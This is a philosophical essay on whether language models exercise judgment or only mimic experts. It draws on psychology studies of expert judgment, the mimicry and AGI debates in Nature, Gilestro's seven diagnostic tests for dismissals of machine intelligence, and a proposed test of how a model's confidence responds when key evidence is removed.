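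The formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ, which is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, using Goldberg's averages. For the psychologist, multiplying by Rₛ (0.77) reduces this to about 0.24, and the second term adds back about 0.05, because C was 0.08. The psychologists' departures from their own formulas therefore contained some insight, but not enough to offset the noise. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, much of the noise cancelled out, and the average (0.35) was slightly more accurate than its own formula (0.33).

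This result is awkward for a tempting defence of machine judgment. If an imitator could never outdo what it imitates, then a model with a better record than experts would have to be doing more than imitating them. Goldberg's formulas did outdo what they imitated, and few people would credit a sum of eleven weighted scores with judgment. A language model that had absorbed many experts' opinions might likewise beat the average expert by smoothing out individual lapses. (That wouldn't explain the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, where the smoothed opinion of the experts was wrong.)

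### Experts' reports of their own reasons

Hoffman also checked whether judges could describe how they used the information. He asked them to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered, then compared the points with the weights in the fitted formulas. The points closely matched the weights for one judge of intelligence, but matched less well for Judge 15, whose ratings the formula had predicted almost perfectly.

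One psychologist in a related study told an interviewer that he looked for an overall pattern, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman built a formula with these features. Its correlation with the psychologist's ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but cautioned that he had a sample of one. By his own argument, a better-fitting formula doesn't prove that the psychologist's account was false.

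In later experiments, people gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

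In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had, much as some models described features of medical images they had never received.

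Neither study tested experts, and participants had little at stake in their answers. A single shopper also couldn't notice the effect of position, which shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. A radiologist who can point to a shadow on a scan and later sees the biopsy result is in a much better position to learn what she relies on. But Hoffman's judges suggest that practice with professional material doesn't guarantee an accurate account. A critic who treats experts' stated reasons as a record of their thinking, while dismissing a model's as unfaithful, needs evidence that the experts' reasons are more accurate.

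### Comparing machines with an idealised human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013, in work on animal minds, for judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated picture of human ability. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) finds the same bias in four criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit loopholes in their rewards instead of solving the problem. He replies, among other things, that human decisions are opaque too, that people are notorious for gaming rewards, and that human learning involves more examples than people usually assume.

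Some of Buckner's replies may be weaker than others. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Only a generous count of human experience would close that gap. Buckner also claims only that critics should examine the human side of the comparison as sceptically as the network side, not that he has shown networks think as people do.

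Buckner left language aside but expected the same biases there. People who retold the news study clearly showed these biases when they credited the volunteers with careful reasoning that nobody had recorded.

Holding a machine to an ideal can be reasonable. An editor can fairly expect anyone who rates sources to find out who owns an outlet, whether or not most people do. But it would be a mistake to fail a model for skipping this step and pass a person who also skipped it. Gilestro's diagnostic tests include a consistency test, which checks whether a critic would apply the same standard to humans. He doesn't consider a single failure conclusive, because there may be a good reason to apply different standards.

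### Whether a shared build justifies a difference

One good reason to treat human experts differently is that people have similar brains and bodies and grow up in broadly similar ways. Someone who has changed her mind after reading a page has some grounds for thinking that other people do the same. Her grounds are weaker for a language model, which is built very differently and learned in another way. The experiments on self-report show that people misidentify their reasons, which weakens the inference a little, but they don't show that people never act on reasons.

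The argument from shared biology is strongest for abilities that nearly everyone has, and much weaker for expertise. A wine critic has the same kind of brain as the rest of us, but this doesn't show that she can tell a good vintage from a bad one, or that she judged a wine by its taste rather than its label. Shared biology makes it likely that an expert can weigh evidence, but it is little evidence that she did so in a particular case.

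Step 2 of the parity reply is also false for some experts, because part of their process is observable. An analyst who phones a publisher, searches a company register and files her notes leaves a record that a colleague can check. A model that uses search tools also leaves a record, although in either case the record may not show how much each finding counted toward the judgment.

Under Bayes' rule, an observer can start with different levels of confidence in a human and a language model, because they are built differently, without applying a double standard. Suppose the observer is initially 90% confident that a human analyst judges outlets on the evidence, but only 10% confident that a language model does. Both then pass the two invented tests described earlier, the ordinary one and the difficult one, which together multiply the odds by 19. The observer's confidence rises to 99.4% for the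 analyst and 68% for the model. If the model passed another independent test as strong as the difficult one, confidence in it would rise to 97%. The same rule applies to both, and the gap in confidence narrows as evidence accumulates.

### The mimicry argument about consciousness

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give another reason for treating people and machines differently. It concerns how much weight the evidence deserves, not how confident an observer should be before seeing it.

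A rattlesnake's rattle is good evidence of venom. A gopher snake makes a similar sound by shaking its tail in dry brush, but its bite isn't venomous. It evolved this behaviour because of how other animals react to anything that sounds like a rattlesnake. Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a mimic when the best explanation for its showing a sign is that the sign resembles another creature's, and that an audience takes the original sign to indicate some further feature. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in this sense, because the intention to greet someone explains the word in a person but not in the toy.

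They think language models have the same structure. ChatGPT writes that Sacramento is the capital of California because people have written so, and because its makers designed it for readers who will take the sentence as information. If people had written something else, the model would have too, even if the capital were the same. Their argument is then:

1. When something is a mimic, the sign isn't normally enough to infer the feature.
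2. Many AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness.
3. So we can't infer from those signs that these systems are conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that the systems lack consciousness. A mimic may still be conscious, but someone has to show this by other means. They also accept that two beings identical in every respect that matters for consciousness must either both be conscious or both lack it. But they reject the idea that equal behaviour always warrants equal belief in consciousness, since we may know that one being was built to imitate and the other wasn't.

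This point about likelihood ratios is sound. If a system would produce a friendly greeting whether or not it felt friendly, the greeting is almost no evidence of how it feels.

The argument's implications for judgment are less clear, because experts also learn from other experts' verdicts. A trainee analyst, for example, rates outlets and then finds out how her senior colleagues rated them. If learning this way made someone a mimic, whole professions would consist of mimics. Turing raised a similar doubt about originality, asking who could be certain that their original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Gilestro adds that nobody asks mathematicians to prove they never saw a similar problem during their education.

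Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a child can copy a word without being a mimic. A child who hears "blicket" while looking at a blicket, and repeats it, has copied the word, but she isn't mimicking, because she says it out of an understanding that it names the object. The same distinction applies to trainees. A trainee who has learned to notice what her seniors notice isn't a mimic in this sense, but one who has learned only to say what pleases them is.

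Whether a model's verdicts are mimicry depends on what explains them, not just on the fact that the model learned from human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober emphasise the first stage of training, in which similarity to human text is the only target. They grant that rewards for correct answers make later models less purely mimics, but they think the core abilities still come from the first stage. They write that the argument will no longer apply if developers ever train models mainly through direct engagement with the world.

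Judgment is also easier to test than consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober remark that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, and that a mimic could fool a godlike observer only by acquiring the feature it mimicked. Nobody agrees on what such an observer would look for to detect consciousness, but we have a fair idea of how to detect judgment, because someone who weighs reasons will change the verdict when the reasons change. The mimicry argument is therefore strong against a model's statement that it "carefully weighed" an outlet's record, since people often write such things. It is much weaker against a pattern of correct changes across new cases, because the model could not have copied that pattern from human text.

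### Whether only the human mind is a black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes. He is replying to Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued in the same journal that models' behaviour already shows human-level intelligence. Vannacci argues that because we don't fully understand how the human mind works, we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of people's intelligent behaviour, and don't need one. For language models we do have a rival explanation, the statistical prediction of tokens, and he considers it sufficient. To establish artificial general intelligence, he writes, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

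No computer program could meet that requirement if its designers knew how it worked, because everything a program does comes from its mechanism. Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is not impossible in principle, but his requirement would rule it out for any program we understood.

The requirement also creates a problem when applied to people. If neuroscientists one day explained completely how nerve cells produce speech and action, a known mechanism would be sufficient to explain human behaviour, and by Vannacci's reasoning we would no longer have grounds to call anyone intelligent. Gilestro makes the same point about the claim that models "just" predict tokens. He says that brains just propagate electrochemical signals and no single neuron reasons, but that it would be absurd to conclude that people don't reason.

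Vannacci could answer that intelligence is what all those signals add up to. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a network's calculations add up to the same thing. Turing noticed the underlying temptation in 1950, writing that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do something impressive, people tend to think the method "rather base".

We also only partly know how language models work, and Vannacci acknowledges that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace. In one respect, though, models are easier to inspect than human experts, since researchers can read and alter their activations. Gilestro thinks this transparency should make us more confident that a system is doing something interesting. I expect it to help whichever answer is right, because it could reveal a memorised list of ratings as easily as a weighing of evidence.

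Vannacci's other, better point is that we get the concept of intelligence from human beings. Similarly, we learned the word "judgment" from what judges, doctors and editors do, so it could hardly turn out that nobody has ever judged anything. This supports step 4 of the parity reply without requiring any research into how experts think.

People can use the word "judgment" without knowing what judgment consists of, just as they used the word "water" for centuries before chemists found out what water was. If psychologists discovered that good editors mostly combine a handful of cues with sensible weights, we would have learned something about editors' judgment. We couldn't then deny that a model has judgment on the ground that it combines the same cues with the same weights.

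### What parity establishes

At most, the parity reply shows that a particular standard is too strict for anyone to meet. Critics who drop that standard still need a better one, and models still have to meet it. A good record can't be enough to meet the new standard, because Goldberg's formulas would then meet it too.

A critic can set a demanding standard as long as it applies equally to human experts and models. If NewsGuard's analysts notice that a corrections policy has gone missing from a page and a model doesn't, the critic has found a real difference between them, which can't be dismissed by pointing out how little we understand human minds. If neither notices, the outlets can fairly complain about both, and the critic has no grounds for calling only the model an imitator.

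## When the dismissal cannot be tested

A critic who holds experts and models to the same standard makes a testable claim, but the claim can later become untestable even if its wording hardly changes. Suppose a critic predicts in January that a model will do badly at rating unfamiliar news outlets, and in March it does well. The critic replies that the new outlets must have resembled familiar ones. That may be true, and it suggests another test with stranger outlets. The doubt remains as testable as it was in January if the critic names that test and the score that would settle it, but not if the critic says only that the model has produced another good imitation.

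AI researchers have complained about this for decades and call it the AI effect. They credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Gilestro finds it in reactions to chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to Go after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and more recently to professional exams and the mathematical olympiad. In each case, he argues, people treated the skill as a mark of intelligence until a machine acquired it. The pattern is suspicious, but some of those people may have had good reasons to change their minds.

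### The seven tests

Gilestro's diagnostic tests are seven questions for someone who denies that a system is intelligent.

| Test | Question for the critic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability (structural) | What evidence would change your mind? | Nothing would, or the critic rejects each criterion once a system meets it |
| Invisible absence (structural) | Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? | The critic accepts that the outputs match an intelligent agent's but denies the "essence" |
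| Ontological precedence (structural) | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is? | The conclusion would be the same whatever the system did |
| Consistency (symptomatic) | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a different standard from living things |
| Goal-post (symptomatic) | Have your criteria changed since a system met them? | The critic dismisses a benchmark they used to accept |
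| Mechanism (symptomatic) | Do you object to how the system works rather than what it does? | The critic dismisses good performance because of the process behind it |
| Contamination (symptomatic) | Do you treat learning as disqualifying? | Training data counts against a model, but education doesn't count against a person |

In the May version, an argument falls into the trap if it fails even one structural test. An argument may fail a symptomatic test and still be sound, because an objection to how a system works is sometimes correct. Gilestro counts symptomatic failures only when a critic makes such objections wholesale, regardless of the particular case. The February version listed all seven tests together without this distinction.

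He scores nine arguments on these tests, and all nine fail the falsifiability test. He scores no examples of justified doubt, so we can't tell from his results how often a reasonable objection would fail the tests. One famous case suggests that a reasonable objection can pass. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was reacting to people's movements, and showed that it usually failed when nobody it could see knew the answer. Pfungst's objection was about how the horse got its answers, which is the warning sign in the mechanism test. But it passes the structural tests, because he would have been proved wrong if the horse had kept answering correctly under those conditions.

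Gilestro condenses the structural tests into a single challenge, the concession test. He asks the critic to imagine that models keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new problems, on reasoning about other people's beliefs and on predicting their own errors, and until researchers find still more sophisticated representations inside them. At what point would the critic concede that this is no longer mimicry? He sets three conditions for an acceptable answer:

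1. It must be operational, meaning that someone could in principle run the test and measure the outcome. "Genuine understanding" doesn't qualify.
2. It must be consistent, so that a person or an animal who met the criterion would get the same credit.
3. The critic must specify it in advance and commit to changing the verdict if a system meets it.

Some honest critics would answer "never". Searle would, because he thinks running a program can't amount to understanding. Gilestro accepts that a critic can avoid the trap while holding that meaning requires a body, or participation in social practices such as promising and correcting. But the critic must offer this as a view about meaning and not use it to deny what a system can do. Gilestro treats three other doubts as open questions that evidence can help answer: whether a model's words connect to the world, whether it recognises norms of correct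 language as norms, and whether training on prediction produces only a simulator of conversation. The concession test therefore works better on critics who deny an ability than on those making a point about a concept, and critics don't always make clear which they are doing.

### A missing essence that changes no prediction

Gilestro also puts the problem in terms of probability. Let I be the claim that a system is intelligent in his sense, B its behaviour, and M what we know about its mechanism, such as how its developers trained it and what researchers have found inside. Bayes' rule gives:

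P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B | I, M) × P(I | M)

The last term is how probable intelligence was before anyone considered the behaviour, given the mechanism. The term before it is how probable the behaviour would be if the system were intelligent. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we work out the right-hand side once for "intelligent" and once for "not intelligent", then scale the two results to add up to 1. (Gilestro writes the right-hand side as P(B, M | I) × P(I), which leads to the same answer.)

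Now suppose a critic says that real intelligence also requires a hidden essence, E, and that a system would behave in exactly the same way with or without it:

P(B | I, E, M) = P(B | I, not E, M)

The likelihood ratio for E is the left side divided by the right side, which is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the behaviour can't affect how confident the critic is that an intelligent system has the essence:

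P(E | I, B, M) = P(E | I, M)

Real intelligence, as this critic defines it, requires both I and E, so its probability is P(I | B, M) × P(E | I, M). Suppose good performance raises the probability of I from 10% to 68%, but the critic thinks that only one in a hundred machines with I would also have the essence, E. The probability of real intelligence then rises from 0.1% to 0.68%. The critic does respond a little to evidence, but the probability can never exceed 1%, because no behaviour can change the one-in-a-hundred estimate. If E makes no difference to the mechanism either, looking inside the machine can't change that estimate.

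None of this proves that the essence is missing, present or imaginary. Behaviour might reveal consciousness very poorly. Gilestro appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. He exempts unobservable things like electrons and genes because they lead to predictions of their own. This principle is a good reason to leave the essence out of an explanation of what a system does.

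Ockham's razor doesn't help much against the suspicion that a system relies on a surface cue, though. In February Gilestro argued that if a system shows every functional marker of understanding, the simplest explanation is that it has something equivalent to understanding. A critic who suspects a surface cue thinks that one of the markers is missing and that nobody has yet tried the cases that would expose this. The two sides predict different results on those cases, so the critic is making an ordinary empirical claim. In the earlier invented example of polished websites that publish fabrications, a competent system was 16 times as likely as a cue-follower to pass.

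The prediction has to distinguish the two views. "The model will sometimes make mistakes" does not, because people who think the model has judgment also expect it to make mistakes.

A critic can also make evidence useless by treating opposite results as support for the same conclusion. Gilestro describes critics who call a model's reasons simulated when it gives them, and who take a lack of reasons as proof that it only correlates. If seeing reasons wouldn't change a critic's confidence, seeing none shouldn't either, because present confidence must equal the average of the confidence the critic would have after each possible result, weighted by each result's probability. A critic can consistently ignore a model's explanations, which may be wise since models sometimes misreport the causes of their answers, but it is inconsistent to ignore explanations when they are given and count their absence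 as evidence.

### Animals and a poet

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to credit animals with humanlike abilities, whatever they do, "anthropodenial". Gilestro quotes de Waal's argument that when two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. That argument relies on the species being related, and language models aren't related to anything alive. Gilestro replied in February that octopuses split from our lineage more than 600 million years ago and evolved their nervous systems independently, yet people readily call them intelligent. So people don't require close kinship. But octopuses, unlike language models, don't learn from a vast archive of human descriptions, so imitation was never a serious explanation of how they open jars.

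Among the critics, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. They say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons had trained on. They are right that the pigeons might have used some simple visual feature. But sorting new pictures correctly is some evidence that the pigeons did more than memorize the old ones, and testing them on further pictures could show how much more they learned.

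Gilestro cites the reception of Phillis Wheatley as a human precedent. He compares only the form of the argument, not the moral stakes. In February he added that being wrong about Wheatley was both a moral and an intellectual failing, while being wrong about a language model would be mainly an intellectual one.

The history is less reliable than Gilestro suggests. The February version repeatedly credits Thomas Jefferson with calling Wheatley an "ape of genius". The phrase doesn't appear in Jefferson's passage about her, and Gilestro removed it in May. It was the only part of the supposed quotation that accused her of imitation. Jefferson called the poems beneath criticism and described them as "published under her name". Richmond (1974), in *Wheatley, Phillis*, points out that this wording also casts doubt on whether she wrote them. So Jefferson seems to have doubted both the quality and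 the authorship of the poems, whereas someone in the mimicry trap accepts the performance but denies the ability behind it.

The oral examination by eighteen eminent Bostonians may never have happened. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, traces the scene to an account by the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr., who openly imagined parts of it, and finds "no known record" of the event. In the statement they signed, the eighteen men attested that "some of the best Judges" had examined Wheatley, but not that they had done so themselves. The only known dated copy is from 28 October 1772, when John Hancock, one of the signers, presided over an emergency town meeting in Boston about who would pay colonial judges. The following February, a merchant wrote in a letter that Wheatley "had a paper drawn up & signd". Brooks concludes that Wheatley or an associate probably collected the signatures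 around the meeting, as part of her own plan to publish in London.

Brooks also gives a different account of the printers. According to the merchant's letter, Wheatley withdrew the poems from Boston because her friends expected better pay in London. In Brooks's account, the buyers who didn't believe a Black author had written the manuscript were in London, where a ship's captain was trying to sell it. *Constitutional Voices* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Wheatley's biographer Vincent Carretta suspects the signers moved in the same social circle as the family that enslaved her and became convinced by talking to her over time.

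Wheatley had to prove something that white poets didn't, so her case is still a good example of a double standard. It is a weaker example of a doubt that no evidence could change, because the men who signed apparently either changed their minds or never doubted her. Gilestro says, correctly, that his criticism of AI sceptics doesn't depend on the historical analogy.

### The exchange in *Nature*

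The seven tests are more informative when applied to both sides of an argument. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test draws a clear line, but argue that we credit other people with intelligence based on their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that the same kind of evidence should count for machines.

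Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes for their university, UC San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second, expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. Chen and colleagues say the leading models had reached the first two levels. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require the third level, perfection, a humanlike design, a body or goals of one's own.

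Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* and published a longer version in Gary Marcus's newsletter. They argue that Chen and his co-authors reach their conclusion by weakening the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, the original standards require such a system to be robust across many environments, cope reliably with new situations, and pursue goals autonomously. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Gilestro, who thinks critics like these are in the trap, cites the same paper for his own definition. Since both sides rely on that definition, much of their disagreement depends on whether success at mathematics, programming, conversation and fiction counts as success in many environments or in only one, text. Gilestro thinks it counts as many but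 admits that this is contestable.

The critics do fairly well on the structural tests because they name failures that someone could measure. They say models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, depend on people to set up and correct their work, and perform worse when conditions change modestly. But they don't say how much improvement would be enough, so a critic could dismiss any amount of it. The point about long reasoning is also weaker now, at least in mathematics, because a model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with a long argument in which every step had to fit the others. Whether the three critics now drop that point would show more about how they treat evidence than anything in their article.

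*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint, makes the same argument. Most of that argument is about what models can't do, although the title sounds like a conclusion drawn from what they are. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgment, error correction or reliable generalisation. The obvious way to learn whether a system corrects its errors is to observe its behaviour. Their claim is easier to defend if they mean only that matching people on a familiar benchmark is little evidence about these abilities.

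They do worse on consistency. As evidence against general intelligence, they cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. We would not measure a person's intelligence by their effect on productivity, and an intelligent system could have little economic effect because it is expensive or because companies are slow to adopt it. Chen and colleagues reject such measures for much the same reason.

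The goal-post test also counts against the other side. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the four authors define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require the tasks that involve a body. Lowering a criterion that a system fails is as suspicious as raising one that it meets. But their expert level is a real test. Earlier models could not do olympiad mathematics, and if later ones still could not, this part of the argument would have failed.

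The clearest example of the trap's reasoning came from a comment on the exchange. Another reader at Daily Nous asked the philosopher Tim Maudlin whether any results alone could convince him that a system was truly intelligent. Maudlin said no, because a lookup table could produce the same outputs. That answer is defensible, since he also accepts evidence about how a system works. But he went on to write that language models "prove" that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. They prove this only if we already know that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Maudlin was writing a quick comment and gives other reasons for his view, but here he uses the models' success to support a conclusion that it might have counted against.

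*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, suggests that the question is badly framed. Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Splitting up the question would make it easier to test, since each ability could have its own criterion.

A vague criterion can also have legal consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If the panel chose its criterion after seeing the system, whichever company lost could accuse it of bias.

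### What would refute the epistemia thesis

In February, Gilestro asked what would count as evidence that a model judges credibility if agreement with expert ratings doesn't. He is right that Loru and colleagues name no result in their paper that would refute their claim. But researchers' failure to say what would change their minds doesn't show that no evidence bears on the claim. Scientists have refuted plenty of claims whose proponents never said what would refute them.

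Whether the thesis can be tested depends on the version. If epistemia means that models rate outlets by word associations instead of the evidence on the page, researchers can test this by altering the pages. If it means that fluent answers give readers a false feeling of knowledge, an experiment could measure what readers believe before and after they see a model's rating. But Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc say that epistemia would persist even in a perfectly accurate system, so no accuracy score could refute their version. They also don't say that passing the tests they propose would refute it. Gilestro's criticism is fair to this last version, but he directed it at the news study.

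In the longer version of their *Nature* reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to naming a result that would refute them. They say that models remain highly confident when the evidence is sparse, conflicting or marked as uncertain, while people become less confident. The news study didn't measure this, but it is a good prediction because finding a model whose confidence fell appropriately would show that they were wrong.

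### When raising the bar is fair

A critic is right to abandon a test that turns out not to measure what people thought it did. In one Turing test, Johnson reports, judges choosing between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the judges would have picked each about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Apparently GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of how a human chats better than people did. That gives a critic reason to want better judges or longer conversations, regardless of whether they dislike the result.

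Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar complaint about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges excused its odd answers. Few people on either side now think the program was intelligent.

Chess is another case where the change was reasonable. People treated skill at chess as a sign of intelligence partly because those who play it well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue could play chess and do almost nothing else. Its victory therefore showed that chess was a worse guide to general ability in machines than in people, and critics who stopped relying on it were responding to new evidence.

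It also matters whether the same person held both the old criterion and the new one. Searle and Block rejected the Turing test as proof of intelligence in the early 1980s, when no machine was close to passing it. A later critic who agrees with them hasn't changed criteria, even if many other people have. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers rejected the test long before models passed it.

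One of his own examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a demand is unfair when it is made. In February he complained that critics now wanted models to solve problems provably absent from their training data, a demand he called "nearly impossible to satisfy". Within months a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. No correct disproof existed before then, so none could have been in its training data. The demand was hard to meet but fair, and he dropped the complaint from the May version.

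A critic who wants to revise a test fairly should be able to show what is wrong with it without mentioning who passed. The correction should apply to people as well as models. For example, if doctors can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing it, a correct answer shouldn't count as evidence of skill with images, whether it comes from a doctor or a model. Finally, the critic needs to set the new pass mark before anyone knows the next result.

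### Failures blamed on the prompt

People who believe that models have judgment can protect that belief in the same way. When a model does badly, they can blame the prompt, an old version of the model or too little time to reason. Any of these explanations may be right, but someone who always finds one is as immune to evidence as the critic who calls every success imitation.

Successes count as evidence only if failures count too. In the earlier invented example, a competent system passed the ordinary test 95% of the time and a cue-follower 80% of the time. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of competence by only 1.19, while a failure divided them by four (0.20 / 0.05). A defender who counts the passes but explains away the failures leaves out the more informative results.

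Trying many prompts and reporting the best result also weakens the evidence. On the difficult test, a competent system passed 80% of the time and a cue-follower 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If the researchers allow ten independent attempts and count any success, the competent system is almost certain to pass, but the cue-follower's chance rises to about 40%, so the ratio falls to 2.5.

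Excuses for a model's mistakes can also be tested. Gilestro blames the old miscounts of the r's in "strawberry" partly on the chunks of text that models receive, and compares them to people's inability to multiply 347 by 892 instantly. A person with a pencil can get 309,524, so the limit was working memory, not understanding of multiplication. Researchers could give the model the letters one at a time. If it then counted correctly, the excuse would be a good one. If it still answered "two", the defender would have to find another explanation or accept the failure.

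Gilestro only partly meets this standard. He argues that people should now start by attributing intelligence to these systems and ask which failures would justify withdrawing it, but he doesn't list any. He does name at least one result that would have counted against him, since he says that finding only memorisation inside the models would have supported the mimicry account. But researchers have already done that test and the result favoured him. A defender should also say what future result would count against the attribution.

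### One doubt with a pass mark

The claim that models stay confident whatever the evidence can become a prediction that both sides accept before anyone sees the results.

Researchers would choose 200 news outlets that started after the model's training ended, change their names, and prepare a file of findings about each one. They would then make two shortened copies of each file, removing the most important findings, such as who owns the outlet and whether it corrects errors, from one copy and the same amount of trivial text from the other. Ten professional analysts and the model would each rate every outlet as reliable or unreliable and state the probability that the rating was correct. No analyst would see both copies of the same file, and the model would receive each copy in a separate conversation, so that none of them could compare the two.

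The score is the average confidence on files missing trivial text minus the average confidence on files missing important findings. A rater who becomes cautious whenever a file looks short would score about zero, because both copies are equally short. Suppose the analysts average 86% confidence on the first set of files and 66% on the second, for a score of 20 points. The critics would predict that the model scores less than half of that, so the pass mark is 10 points.

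This meets Gilestro's three conditions if the researchers also compare each analyst with the other nine in the same way. If several analysts scored less than half the average, missing that mark shouldn't count against a model. If the analysts as a group scored close to zero, the critics would have been wrong about people, regardless of how the model scored.

The model's defenders would choose the prompt in advance, using other outlets, and get only one attempt. If the model scored 3 points, they couldn't blame the prompt. If it scored 14, critics could still doubt that it understands anything, but they could no longer say that it is just as confident when the important evidence is missing.
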